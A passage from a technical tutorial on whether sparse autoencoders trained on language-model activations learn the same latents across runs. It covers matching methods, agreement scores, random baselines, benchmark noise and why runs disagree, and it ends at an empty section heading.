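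Both answers carry over to SAEs. Relabelling becomes matching each latent in one run with a latent in another. Sorting the latents by a single number, such as how often they are active, would not work, because thousands have nearly equal frequencies. SAEs are easier than mixture models in that a latent normally keeps its number for the whole run, because training moves the weights gradually, whereas a chain can swap its labels halfway through. However, a latent may have no counterpart in the other run, which makes matching harder.

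### Quantities that ignore labels

Several useful quantities need no matching. A researcher can compare them between runs directly, using the standard deviation between runs and a practical tolerance.

| Quantity | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Average reconstruction error on new activations | Errors that fall on different inputs in each run |
| Sparsity | Average number of active latents per token | Which latents are active; under TopK the number is fixed in advance |
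| Share of dead latents | Unused capacity | What the remaining latents represent |
| Per-token error | Reconstruction error on each token of a fixed set | Different latents that produce the same reconstruction |
| Downstream loss | The language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Errors that don't affect the model's predictions |

None of these quantities can show whether two runs learned the same latents, even though they can agree very closely between runs. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), the explained variance of SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on the language model Qwen3-8B, differed by at most 0.0002 across three seeds.

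*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that such agreement can mean little. On synthetic data, its SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real activations, it compared fully trained SAEs with baselines whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The baselines scored about as well as the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Two such baselines with unrelated random directions could therefore get nearly the same scores on all three tests.

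### How reliable benchmark scores are

Many researchers also compare SAEs on SAEBench, the most widely used suite of SAE tests. Its scores are label-free, but some are so noisy that the same SAE can score quite differently when retested. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this noise by running each test five times, with different random seeds, on one fixed SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, so any spread in the scores had to come from the test itself.

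| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

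Sparse probing and its newer variant, sae-probes, test whether a few latents can classify texts by a property such as language. RAVEL tests whether editing latents changes one attribute of an entity without affecting others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a deliberately biased probe and measures how much switching off the latents responsible for the bias reduces it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off latents degrades the probe for one class more than the probes for other classes.

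The last column is about 3.93 times the standard deviation (2.78 × √2, where 2.78 comes from the t distribution for five repeats). A difference smaller than this between two SAEs with one score each could easily be noise. For TPP with 50 latents, this threshold is almost as large as the score.

TPP and SCR also failed in ways that averaging can't fix. With 500 latents, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse. On synthetic data with known true features, SCR with many latents was negatively correlated with the SAE's actual quality. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either test to evaluate SAEs. In one configuration in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), doubling the training data lowered the SCR score from 0.200 to −0.084 but left the recovered share of the language model's loss at 0.961. Given SCR's problems, the lower score is weak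 evidence that the SAE became worse.

The audit also separated the effects of SAE design and training seed, much as nested R-hat separates those of initialisation and data order. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture from three seeds each and scored every run at ten checkpoints. The differences between variants were large enough to distinguish confidently from chance on only seven of 34 scores. Four of the seven were basic measures of reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL disentanglement and sae-probes with one and with five latents. On several other scores, a different variant came out best for each of the three seeds.

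Scoring each SAE several times and averaging the results is therefore worthwhile in a multi-run check, because otherwise the test's noise adds to B and looks like disagreement between runs. Using the same evaluation seed for every run hides this noise without showing how large it is.

### Matching on a small example

To find out whether runs share latents, we have to match the latents across runs. Suppose two runs have three latents each, and the cosine similarities between their decoder directions are as follows.

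| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| a3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Best match takes the highest number in each row. It pairs a1 with b1 (0.95), a2 with b1 (0.85) and a3 with b2 (0.75), for an average of 0.85. Two latents share b1, and b3 has no partner. Taking the highest number in each column instead pairs b1 with a1, b2 with a2 and b3 with a3, for an average of 0.68, so the result depends on which run you start from.

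One-to-one matching uses each latent exactly once and maximises the total. Of the six possible assignments here, the best is a1–b1, a2–b2 and a3–b3, with a total of 2.05 and an average of 0.68. The second best, a1–b1, a2–b3 and a3–b2, has a total of 1.85. With thousands of latents, there are too many assignments to list, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows with the cube of the number of latents. Song and colleagues report that comparing two SAEs with 65,536 latents took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

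Best match can count one latent as the counterpart of several, so it overstates agreement when a run has learned near-duplicates. One-to-one matching can leave a latent without a good partner even though a similar direction exists. In the example, a3 resembles b2 but is paired with b3, because pairing b2 with a2 gives a higher total similarity.

On real SAEs, the two methods usually give similar answers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of matched latents overlapped almost completely (0.978, where 1 means identical sets). Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched latents hardly differed between the methods. Best match takes much less computation and evaluates each latent separately, so it suits studies with many runs.

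### Four scores for agreement

The mean maximum cosine averages the best matches:

mean maximum cosine = (1/F) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

where F is the number of latents and aᵢ and bⱼ are decoder directions from the two runs. Because the result depends on the starting run, Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, average the values from both directions.

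The pairwise dictionary correlation of Song and colleagues, which they abbreviate as PW-MCC, uses one-to-one matching instead:

PW-MCC = (1/F) × max over pairings π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

With more than two runs, the score is averaged over all pairs of runs. Despite its name, it is an average cosine between directions and doesn't use activations. Taking the absolute value of each cosine treats a direction and its opposite as equal, which is questionable for SAEs whose activations can't be negative, because a latent that writes v and one that writes −v have opposite effects.

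To test the score, Song and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions. Agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery of the true features, and the two ended at similar values. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of SAE across 16 synthetic settings and found a correlation of 0.90 between decoder agreement and recovery of the true directions. The link is weaker when an SAE has more latents than there are true features.

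An average can hide a mixture of near-perfect and meaningless matches, so many studies report the share of latents whose match has a cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose match the encoders and the decoders separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings choose the same partner and both cosine similarities are above 0.7.

These scores can move in opposite directions, so the choice of score can change the conclusion. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, with and without a penalty on the squared weights. With the penalty, the mean maximum cosine fell from 0.48 to 0.39, and the share of latents with a decoder match above 0.7 fell from 48% to 43%, but the strict share rose from 1.7% to 12.5%.

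The treatment of dead latents affects the score too. In the same experiment, the strict share was 22.5% among the latents that Jedryszek and Crook count as alive, those whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. Dead latents can also inflate a score when two runs share their starting weights, because a latent that dies early in both may keep almost the same direction and look like a perfect match.

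The fourth score, the reappearance rate of Gerasimov and colleagues, describes a single latent. It is the share of other runs that contain a match for a latent from one chosen run, the anchor. They require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for a match, and they call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* adapts this to three runs. A latent is stable if both other runs contain a match, unstable if neither does, and unlabelled if only one does. With so few runs, these labels are much coarser than the original ones.

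The threshold of 0.7 is a convention. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other keeps only 49% of its squared length. At 0.9, the angle is 26 degrees and the projection keeps 81%. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold, fewer latents counted as stable at stricter values, but the order of the SAE types they compared stayed the same. Shares of stable latents are therefore not comparable between studies with different thresholds, though rankings within a study may be fairly robust.

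### Matching by decoder, encoder or activation

Decoder matching compares latents by their output weights and encoder matching compares them by their input weights, so neither needs any data. Requiring the two methods to agree filters out doubtful pairs. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 for latents that both methods paired with the same partner and 0.33 for the rest.

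Activation matching compares when latents are active. It requires running the language model and both SAEs on the same texts, and it is unreliable for latents that are active on only a few of those texts. But it comes closest to how people interpret latents, because they usually start from the texts that activate a latent.

Choi and colleagues compared decoder and activation matching on seven methods, each trained from three seeds on the image model CLIP. For activation matching, they recorded each latent's average activation on 50,000 images and paired latents with similar records. The choice of matching hardly affected the ranking of the methods. Only two methods with close scores swapped places, and only on decoder cosine. For TopK SAEs, each score was higher with the matching chosen to maximise it. The average decoder cosine was 0.558 with decoder matching and 0.525 with activation matching,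 while the average similarity of the activation records was 0.696 with decoder matching and 0.715 with activation matching.

A method can also rank high on agreement in directions but low on agreement in activations. MP-SAE, one of the seven methods, selects its active latents one at a time and had the second-highest decoder cosine (0.694) but the second-lowest correlation between the activations of matched latents (0.276).

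Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, found the reverse in SAEs for small networks that solve physics equations. The matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.265 to 0.270, barely above the 0.255 for random dictionaries. Yet each latent's activations correlated at 0.81 to 0.86 on average with those of its best match in another run. Patil and colleagues explain that the networks' activity varied in only a few dimensions, so many sets of directions could produce the same activations. They therefore interpret latents through their activations. But all the activations are then smooth functions of the same few quantities, so a latent could correlate strongly with the best of 512 candidates even if it had no real counterpart in the other run.

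### What random dictionaries would score

Any matching method selects for similarity between features, so even unrelated dictionaries show some agreement. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how large this random baseline is.

For best match, one can estimate it as follows. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, and is close to normally distributed. Each latent has F candidates in the other run. The chance that a given candidate lies more than t standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−t²/2), so the expected number of such candidates is about F × e^(−t²/2). The best candidate lies near the point where this number is 1, which is at t = √(2 ln F). Dividing by √d gives

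random baseline ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, this is √(19.4/768), or about 0.16. The true value is lower, about 0.14, because the tail estimate omits a factor that makes large values rarer. If the score uses absolute cosines, each candidate has two chances to match, which replaces F with 2F and barely changes the result.

Liu derives the baseline more exactly from the distribution of the largest of many such cosines. The predictions came within 0.03% of measured baselines in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. This is far more precise than judging an SAE requires, so the simple case doesn't need simulation.

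The baseline depends mainly on the number of dimensions, since it varies only with the logarithm of F. In 128 dimensions, 512 random latents have a mean maximum cosine of about 0.27. Patil and colleagues measured a slightly lower value, 0.255, for dictionaries of this size because they used one-to-one matching, which can't pair every latent with its most similar counterpart. Each score therefore needs its own baseline, and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* uses one for every stability measure it reports.

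Liu reports agreement as a multiple of the baseline, such as 2.44 for the SAEs that reached 0.73. These multiples are hard to compare between models because their maximum depends on the baseline. It is 3.3 when the baseline is 0.30 and about 7 when the baseline is 0.14. An alternative is to report the share of the possible improvement, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), which is 0.61 in Liu's case and 1 for perfect agreement in any number of dimensions.

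The baseline for the share above 0.7 is practically zero in 768 dimensions, because a cosine of 0.7 lies 19 standard deviations above the mean. But this calculation assumes that random directions are spread evenly over all dimensions. If the directions of both dictionaries lay mostly within the same 100 dimensions, the formula would give a baseline of 0.44. Drawing random directions with the same covariance as the trained ones accounts for this concentration.

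A harder test is to train SAEs on a model with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2. Few latents were stable across seeds over a wide range of thresholds, whereas SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group. This indicates that the stability came from what GPT-2 had learned and not just from the SAE's training procedure.

### Pairs of runs are not independent

The 36 pairs formed by nine runs are not independent measurements, because each run appears in eight pairs. If one run is unusual, all eight of its scores are low.

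Suppose the score of a pair is a constant plus one contribution from each run, each with variance s². With R runs, the average over all pairs has variance 4s²/R. Treating the R(R − 1)/2 pairs as independent gives 4s²/(R(R − 1)), which is too small by a factor of R − 1. With nine runs, the resulting standard error is too small by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

A simple remedy is the jackknife:

1. Leave out one run, together with all its pairs, and average the remaining scores.
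2. Repeat this for every run, which gives R averages.
3. Add up the squared deviations of these averages from their mean, multiply by (R − 1)/R and take the square root.

The resulting standard error accounts for the overlap between pairs. The reappearance rate avoids this problem if the anchor stays fixed, because the other runs are independent of one another. The rate then describes only that anchor's latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the calculation with five anchors.

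Matchings between different pairs of runs can also be inconsistent. For example, latent 5 of run A may match latent 80 of run B, which matches latent 12 of run C, while latent 5 of run A matches latent 300 of run C directly. Matching every run to a single anchor run avoids these inconsistencies, but the result again depends on which run is the anchor.

### An R-hat for a matched latent

Once latents are matched, a natural number to monitor is a latent's activation on a fixed set of tokens. It might seem that the tokens could play the part of draws, with each run's activations forming a chain. But R-hat ignores the order of the draws, so two latents that are equally active on entirely different tokens would pass. The comparison has to be made token by token:

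1. Choose an anchor run and match the latents of the other runs to it.
2. Record the activations of the anchor latent and its partners on the same tokens.
3. Rescale each run's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the tokens.
4. For each token, compute the variance between runs. The average over all tokens is B.
5. Use the variance across tokens within a run as W, which is 1 after rescaling.
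6. Compute R-hat = √(1 + B/W).

Here W measures how strongly the latent responds to different tokens, so unlike the variation between checkpoints, it doesn't vanish when the learning rate falls. With this rescaling, B equals 1 − r, where r is the average correlation between the runs' activations. Therefore

R-hat = √(2 − r)

The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and about 1.41 for unrelated activations. A value of 1.01 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.98, and a value of 1.1 corresponds to 0.79. The usual thresholds are based on a relationship with effective sample size that doesn't hold here, so it is better to choose a minimum correlation in advance.

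The set of tokens has to be large because latents are rarely active. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, stable latents were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, or about 44 and 18 tokens out of 10,000. Keeping only the tokens that activate the anchor latent would save computation but hide every case where a partner is active and the anchor is not.

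Matching makes this R-hat too low, because each partner is the most similar latent out of thousands. With activation matching on 100 tokens, a calculation like the one for random directions suggests that the best of 16,384 unrelated latents would have a correlation of about √(19.4/100) = 0.44 with the anchor. For two runs, R-hat would then be 1.25 instead of 1.41. Sparse activations make high chance correlations even more likely. Structure that all latents share can lower R-hat further. The correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 that Patil and colleagues found give R-hats of 1.07 to 1.09, which would pass a threshold of 1.1 even though the decoder directions agree barely more than random ones.

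Matching features on one set of tokens and computing R-hat on another removes the part of this bias due to chance. Matching by decoder direction has a similar effect because it doesn't use activations. With three or more runs, one can also compare the anchor's partners with each other. Each partner was chosen to resemble the anchor, not the other partners, so if each correlates with the anchor at 0.44 purely by chance, they should correlate with each other at about 0.44², or 0.19. These methods don't remove similarity that comes from shared structure. Accounting for that requires a control, such as SAEs trained on a random model.

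Computing R-hat only for latents that pass the 0.7 threshold also biases the result, because it excludes the latents that disagree most and makes the runs look as if they had converged. For example, every matched latent could have an R-hat of 1.02 while 70% of latents have no match. The share of matched latents therefore belongs next to any summary of their R-hat values. Even two matched latents with a low R-hat may behave differently under intervention.

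## Finding out why sparse autoencoder runs disagree

A low agreement score can have at least three causes, which can occur together. The runs may have stopped too early, in which case agreement still rises with more training. The training objective may have several equally good solutions, in which case agreement levels off below 1 however long the runs last. Or the runs may have learned different latents whose directions span much the same subspace. The third cause is a special case of the second, but it deserves its own test because the runs still agree on the subspace.

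### Too little training

Agreement between the SAEs trained on Liu's arithmetic transformer kept rising for over 1,000 epochs, although their loss had flattened by epoch 20. Anyone who compared them at epoch 20 would have concluded that they had no reproducible directions. Liu found the same delay in three Pythia language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

On layer 21 of the largest model, Liu also varied the number of latents from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of dimensions in which they vary appreciably). With enough training, every width ended at 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline, and the threshold beyond which wider SAEs had seemed unstable disappeared. For dictionaries of this size in 1,024 dimensions, the baseline is about 0.10 to 0.12, so the final mean maximum cosine would be around 0.5, still far from full agreement.

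*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar delay in SAEs trained with little compute on cached activations. Reconstruction could look converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Agreement in activations and function lagged further behind, so a flat decoder curve alone is not enough to show that training is finished.

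Plotting agreement against training length, ideally on a logarithmic scale, tests whether runs disagree because they were trained too briefly. A curve that looks flat between 90,000 and 100,000 steps may still be rising between 100,000 and a million. Checkpoints from a single set of runs can mislead because, if the learning rate falls to zero at the end of each run, the weights stop changing and agreement flattens whether or not the runs have converged. It is safer to train a separate set of runs for each length, each with its complete learning-rate schedule.

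High agreement early in training can also be misleading. Some training procedures resample dead latents, giving them new weights partway through. In Liu's experiment, resampling raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, above the 0.73 that runs without resampling eventually reached. Agreement then fell below the level of those runs. Liu attributes the spike to the training dynamics, not to anything the SAEs had learned.

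In the most extensive version of this test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained sets of SAEs on GPT-2 with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and measured the share of unstable latents, which reappear in almost no other run. This share fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. It was already 8% to 10% in their experiments with one billion tokens, so ten times as much data removed few, if any, of the remaining unstable latents. The share of stable latents was still growing at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly.

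### Rare latents

An overall curve can hide such differences, so it helps to break agreement down by how often latents are active, as Song and colleagues did for a pair of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
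| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens. At these rates, a latent in the rarest group would have been active on at most about 1,200 of them, which gives it few examples to learn from. If that is the problem, longer runs should help.

Longer training will not help if the dictionary is too small. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on synthetic data with 800 true features, and agreement between runs was only 0.60. When they grouped the true features into clusters, some much more common than others, the number of latents per cluster grew roughly as the cluster's probability to the power 1.34. A cluster twice as common as another got about 2.5 times as many latents. Rare clusters got too few latents to represent their features separately, and different runs can leave out different features. If rare latents still disagree after much longer training,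 the next thing to change is the number of latents.

Frequency doesn't fully explain the disagreement between runs, however. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active latents tended to have a counterpart in every other run and the rarest ones in none. But the relationship was not monotonic, and many unmatched latents were active more often than the average latent shared by all nine runs.

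### Several equally good solutions

Paulo and Belrose reported 30% overlap for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the output of an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where both work, gave 53% for Pythia SAEs of the same description. The later paper's 42% replaces that figure.

The cosines between matched latents formed two separate clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. This pattern fits runs that have settled on partly different sets of features, which Paulo and Belrose attribute to the many local optima of the SAE loss. If every latent had only been a little short of its final direction, the cosines would probably have formed a single broad cluster.

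Some unmatched latents respond to real patterns, and each run apparently picks up some that another misses. In one run, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but a substantial share of those found in only one run also scored well.

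Matched latents with a low cosine similarity usually don't represent the same concept. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the descriptions of matched latents were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.113 averaged 1.7.

Paulo and Belrose then varied the training settings one at a time. Overlap fell when they added latents or allowed more latents to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. They use this to argue against one popular explanation for the disagreement, feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a latent for "lion" is active. Longer training and fewer active latents both tend to increase absorption, but both raised overlap, which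 should have fallen if runs differed mainly in which features absorbed which. The argument is indirect, since the usual measure of absorption was not designed for SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

Overlap between runs also depends on the sparsity rule. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty (a penalty on total activation) had more overlap than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK worsens the problem of local optima because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the weights can push one latent out of the top k and bring in another, which makes the output jump.

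Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 allow sparsity rules to be compared at equal reconstruction quality. JumpReLU, one such rule, passes a latent's activation only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
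| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAEs had high agreement, but their reconstruction was considerably worse. The last two rows are more informative because they have the same explained variance, yet JumpReLU has only a third as many unstable latents. JumpReLU also used 13 more active latents per token, but these are less likely to explain its advantage because disagreement increased with the number of active latents in the TopK rows.

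### A proof that exact solutions can differ

Delisle and Tan (2026) prove in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that there are infinitely many ways for a TopK SAE to perfectly reconstruct rank-one data, in which every input is a multiple of a single unit vector v. The obvious solution is a latent that points along v and a second that points the opposite way for negative multiples. But two latents that lean away from v on opposite sides also work, because their components perpendicular to v cancel.

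Suppose v is (1, 0, 0). One run learns the directions

(0.5, 0.866, 0) and (0.5, −0.866, 0)

and another run learns

(0.5, 0, 0.866) and (0.5, 0, −0.866)

In each run, the two directions add up to v, so giving both latents an activation of 4 reconstructs the input 4v exactly. Yet the cosine between any direction in one run and any direction in the other is only 0.25.

Each of these directions makes an angle of 60 degrees with v. For a general angle θ, the cosine between the runs is cos²θ, and each activation is a/(2 cos θ) for the input av. The cosine is 0.03 at 80 degrees and approaches zero as θ approaches 90 degrees. Negative inputs need a second pair of latents with the opposite directions. The result therefore holds whenever the activations have at least three dimensions and the SAE has at least four latents, of which at least two can be active at once.

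Real activations in many language models have a nearly rank-one component. Certain tokens produce massive activations, values far larger than the rest, in a few dimensions. As a result, the first principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied. In each of their SAEs, 38 to 106 latents, about 1% of those alive, were partly aligned with this component and reconstructed it together. At most 2.6% of these latents had a match above 0.7 in another run.

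Switching off one of these few latents has a large effect because it breaks the cancellation. In the example at 60 degrees, removing one of the two active latents causes as much squared error as removing both. At 80 degrees, it causes eight times as much as removing both. The usual way to find important latents is to switch off each one and measure the damage, so these latents rank at the top. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

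### Breaking the tie

The proof also suggests a way to test whether the objective has several equally good solutions. Two leaning latents need a larger total activation than one aligned latent (2a instead of a at 60 degrees), but the TopK loss doesn't penalize the difference. Adding a small penalty on total activation gives the aligned latent a lower loss. If agreement then rises while reconstruction and sparsity stay the same, the original objective had several equally good solutions, and the seed determined which one each run found.

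Delisle and Tan tried this on GPT-2, with five runs at each penalty strength, all using the same data order. The share of the 50 most important latents with a match rose from 6.4% without the penalty to 94.9% with the strongest penalty. The average number of active latents fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction fell only from 0.1394 to 0.1387. The penalty also didn't force the SAEs into the obvious solution. The number of partly aligned latents grew from about 65 to 1,307 per run, but 72% of them now had a match.

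Across the whole dictionary, the same penalty raised the share of matched latents only from 46% to 57%. Ties of this kind explain nearly all the disagreement among the most important latents in GPT-2, but only about a fifth of the disagreement overall. On Pythia-1.4B, a penalty ten times stronger than the largest used on GPT-2 raised agreement across the dictionary from 62.5% to 88%, but reconstruction error also rose by a fifth. A penalty that strong changes which solutions count as good instead of just choosing among equally good ones.

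Two further experiments cast some doubt on the idea that the solutions are equally good. In one, Delisle and Tan started one latent along the dominant direction and trained as usual, without the penalty. The number of partly aligned latents fell from a median of 65 to one, and agreement among the top 50 rose to 68%, but the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction also rose, from 0.149 to 0.165. In the other, they restarted only a group of latents related to that direction and trained the new ones for 5,000 steps. None of 40 attempts across eight models came within 1% of the error that the original group reached with the same amount of extra training. The rest of the dictionary seems to adapt to whichever solution a run finds, so parts of different solutions can't simply be swapped.

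### Why Song and colleagues found high agreement

Song and colleagues concluded that high consistency is attainable, particularly with TopK, which is nearly the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's conclusion. Song and colleagues got an average matched cosine of about 0.80 on the same language model, Pythia-160M.

They begin from a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. It assumes the spark condition, under which two different codes with at most k active latents never produce the same output. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of inputs exactly, they must be the same up to the order and scale of their columns. The theorem doesn't contradict the rank-one proof, because data that vary in only one direction are not varied enough.

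How varied the data must be is the difficulty in practice. For a dictionary of F latents, the theorem guarantees uniqueness with a particular set of

k × (F choose k)²

inputs, where "F choose k" is the number of ways to pick k latents out of F. With 16,384 latents and only two active at a time, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ inputs, and Song and colleagues trained on 5 × 10⁸ tokens. Fewer inputs may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't promise it. Real SAEs also never reconstruct activations exactly. Song and colleagues accordingly treat high agreement on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency and not as a guarantee.

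On synthetic data that come closer to these conditions, with 16 true features and three active at a time, their TopK SAEs scored 0.97 out of 1 for recovering the true features, while ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. The TopK SAEs had an advantage because they were set to the correct number of active features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the same kind of dictionary theory, in which a unique dictionary is possible in principle, but argue that SAEs as normally trained are likely to learn different dictionaries in different runs. They trace this to specific properties of the architecture and training procedure, and improve stability by changing them.

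The two experiments on Pythia-160M also differ in almost every setting.

| | Song and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Residual stream, layer 8 | MLP output, sixth layer |
| Latents | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Training data | 500 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Weight updates | About 250,000 | About 122,000 |
| Choice of settings | The configuration with the highest agreement | Varied one at a time |
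| Score | Average cosine of matched decoder directions | Share with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 |
| Result | About 0.80 | 42% |

The difference in scores explains part of the gap. In the pair of SAEs that Song and colleagues examined latent by latent, 83% of matched directions had a cosine above 0.58. Together with an average of 0.80, this implies that between about half and 83% would pass a threshold of 0.7, and requiring the encoders to agree as well would lower that share. But some of the gap is real. Even among latents whose encoder and decoder matches coincided, Paulo and Belrose's average was only 0.72, so their overall average must have been lower. The 0.72 appears to include encoder cosines, so the comparison is inexact.

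Song and colleagues chose the configuration with the highest agreement, which must also have raised their result. Their 0.80 is therefore an estimate of the agreement that careful tuning can achieve, not of the agreement to expect from an SAE tuned for reconstruction.

Greater width probably contributes to disagreement between runs, though not in every case. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the share of matched latents was slightly lower with 4,096 latents (87.0%) than with 512. It dropped much further at 32,768, but those SAEs also had twice as many active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents at three layers in each of three models. On Gemma 2 2B, the wider SAEs had a smaller share of stable latents at all three layers, with a drop from 68% to 51% at layer 18. At layer 4 of GPT-2, however, the share of stable latents rose from 34% to 39%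 with width, and the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9%.

Training length is harder to judge because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens but only half as many updates. Latents from the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) may also be more reproducible than latents from an MLP output in some models and less reproducible in others. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for MLP outputs in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

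None of this explains why Song and colleagues found more agreement for TopK than for ReLU. Delisle and Tan found the reverse in all eight models where they compared the two. In GPT-2, for example, 78% of ReLU latents had a match, compared with 47% of TopK latents. One possible reason is that the studies treat rare latents differently. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many latents that were almost never active and hardly resembled their matches, which lowered the average. Delisle and Tan left out latents active on less than about 0.1% of tokens. Scoring one set of SAEs with and without rare latents would show how much this matters, and would take far less compute than training new ones.

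### The same subspace, divided differently

Suppose the unmatched latents of run A point along the four axes of a four-dimensional subspace, and those of run B point along

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½)

Every cosine between the runs is either 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7. A score based only on individual latents would show complete disagreement, even though the two sets of latents span the same subspace.

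To test for this, put the unmatched decoder directions of run B into a matrix X and find the r directions that best summarise the unmatched latents of run A. Then project X onto those r directions and compute

share captured = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

where P is the projection and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. In the example the share is 1 for r = 4. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture about 4/768, or 0.5%.

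Gerasimov and colleagues applied this test to their 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable. The remaining two fifths or so reappeared in some runs but not in others.

The r directions that best summarised the unstable latents of one run captured nearly as much of the unstable latents in another run as that run's own best r directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone also did almost as well on a run it had not seen as on the run it was trained on, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of around 0.7 on both. The unstable latents therefore lie in much the same region from run to run.

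That region is still large, though. The effective rank of the unstable directions was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the same number of stable directions. A random subspace that large would capture about 60% of any set of directions by chance, so a high captured share means little unless r is well below the effective rank.

Delisle and Tan report this baseline explicitly for a different group of latents, those unusually aligned with the dominant direction. They average the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces of two runs, which gives 1 for identical subspaces. The average was 0.68 on GPT-2, against 0.59 for random subspaces of the same size, and 0.36 on Qwen-2.5-7B, against 0.04. The Qwen result is stronger evidence of a shared subspace because it is further above its baseline. In both models, though, a different choice of directions within one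 subspace leaves a good deal of the disagreement unexplained.

### What the unstable latents do

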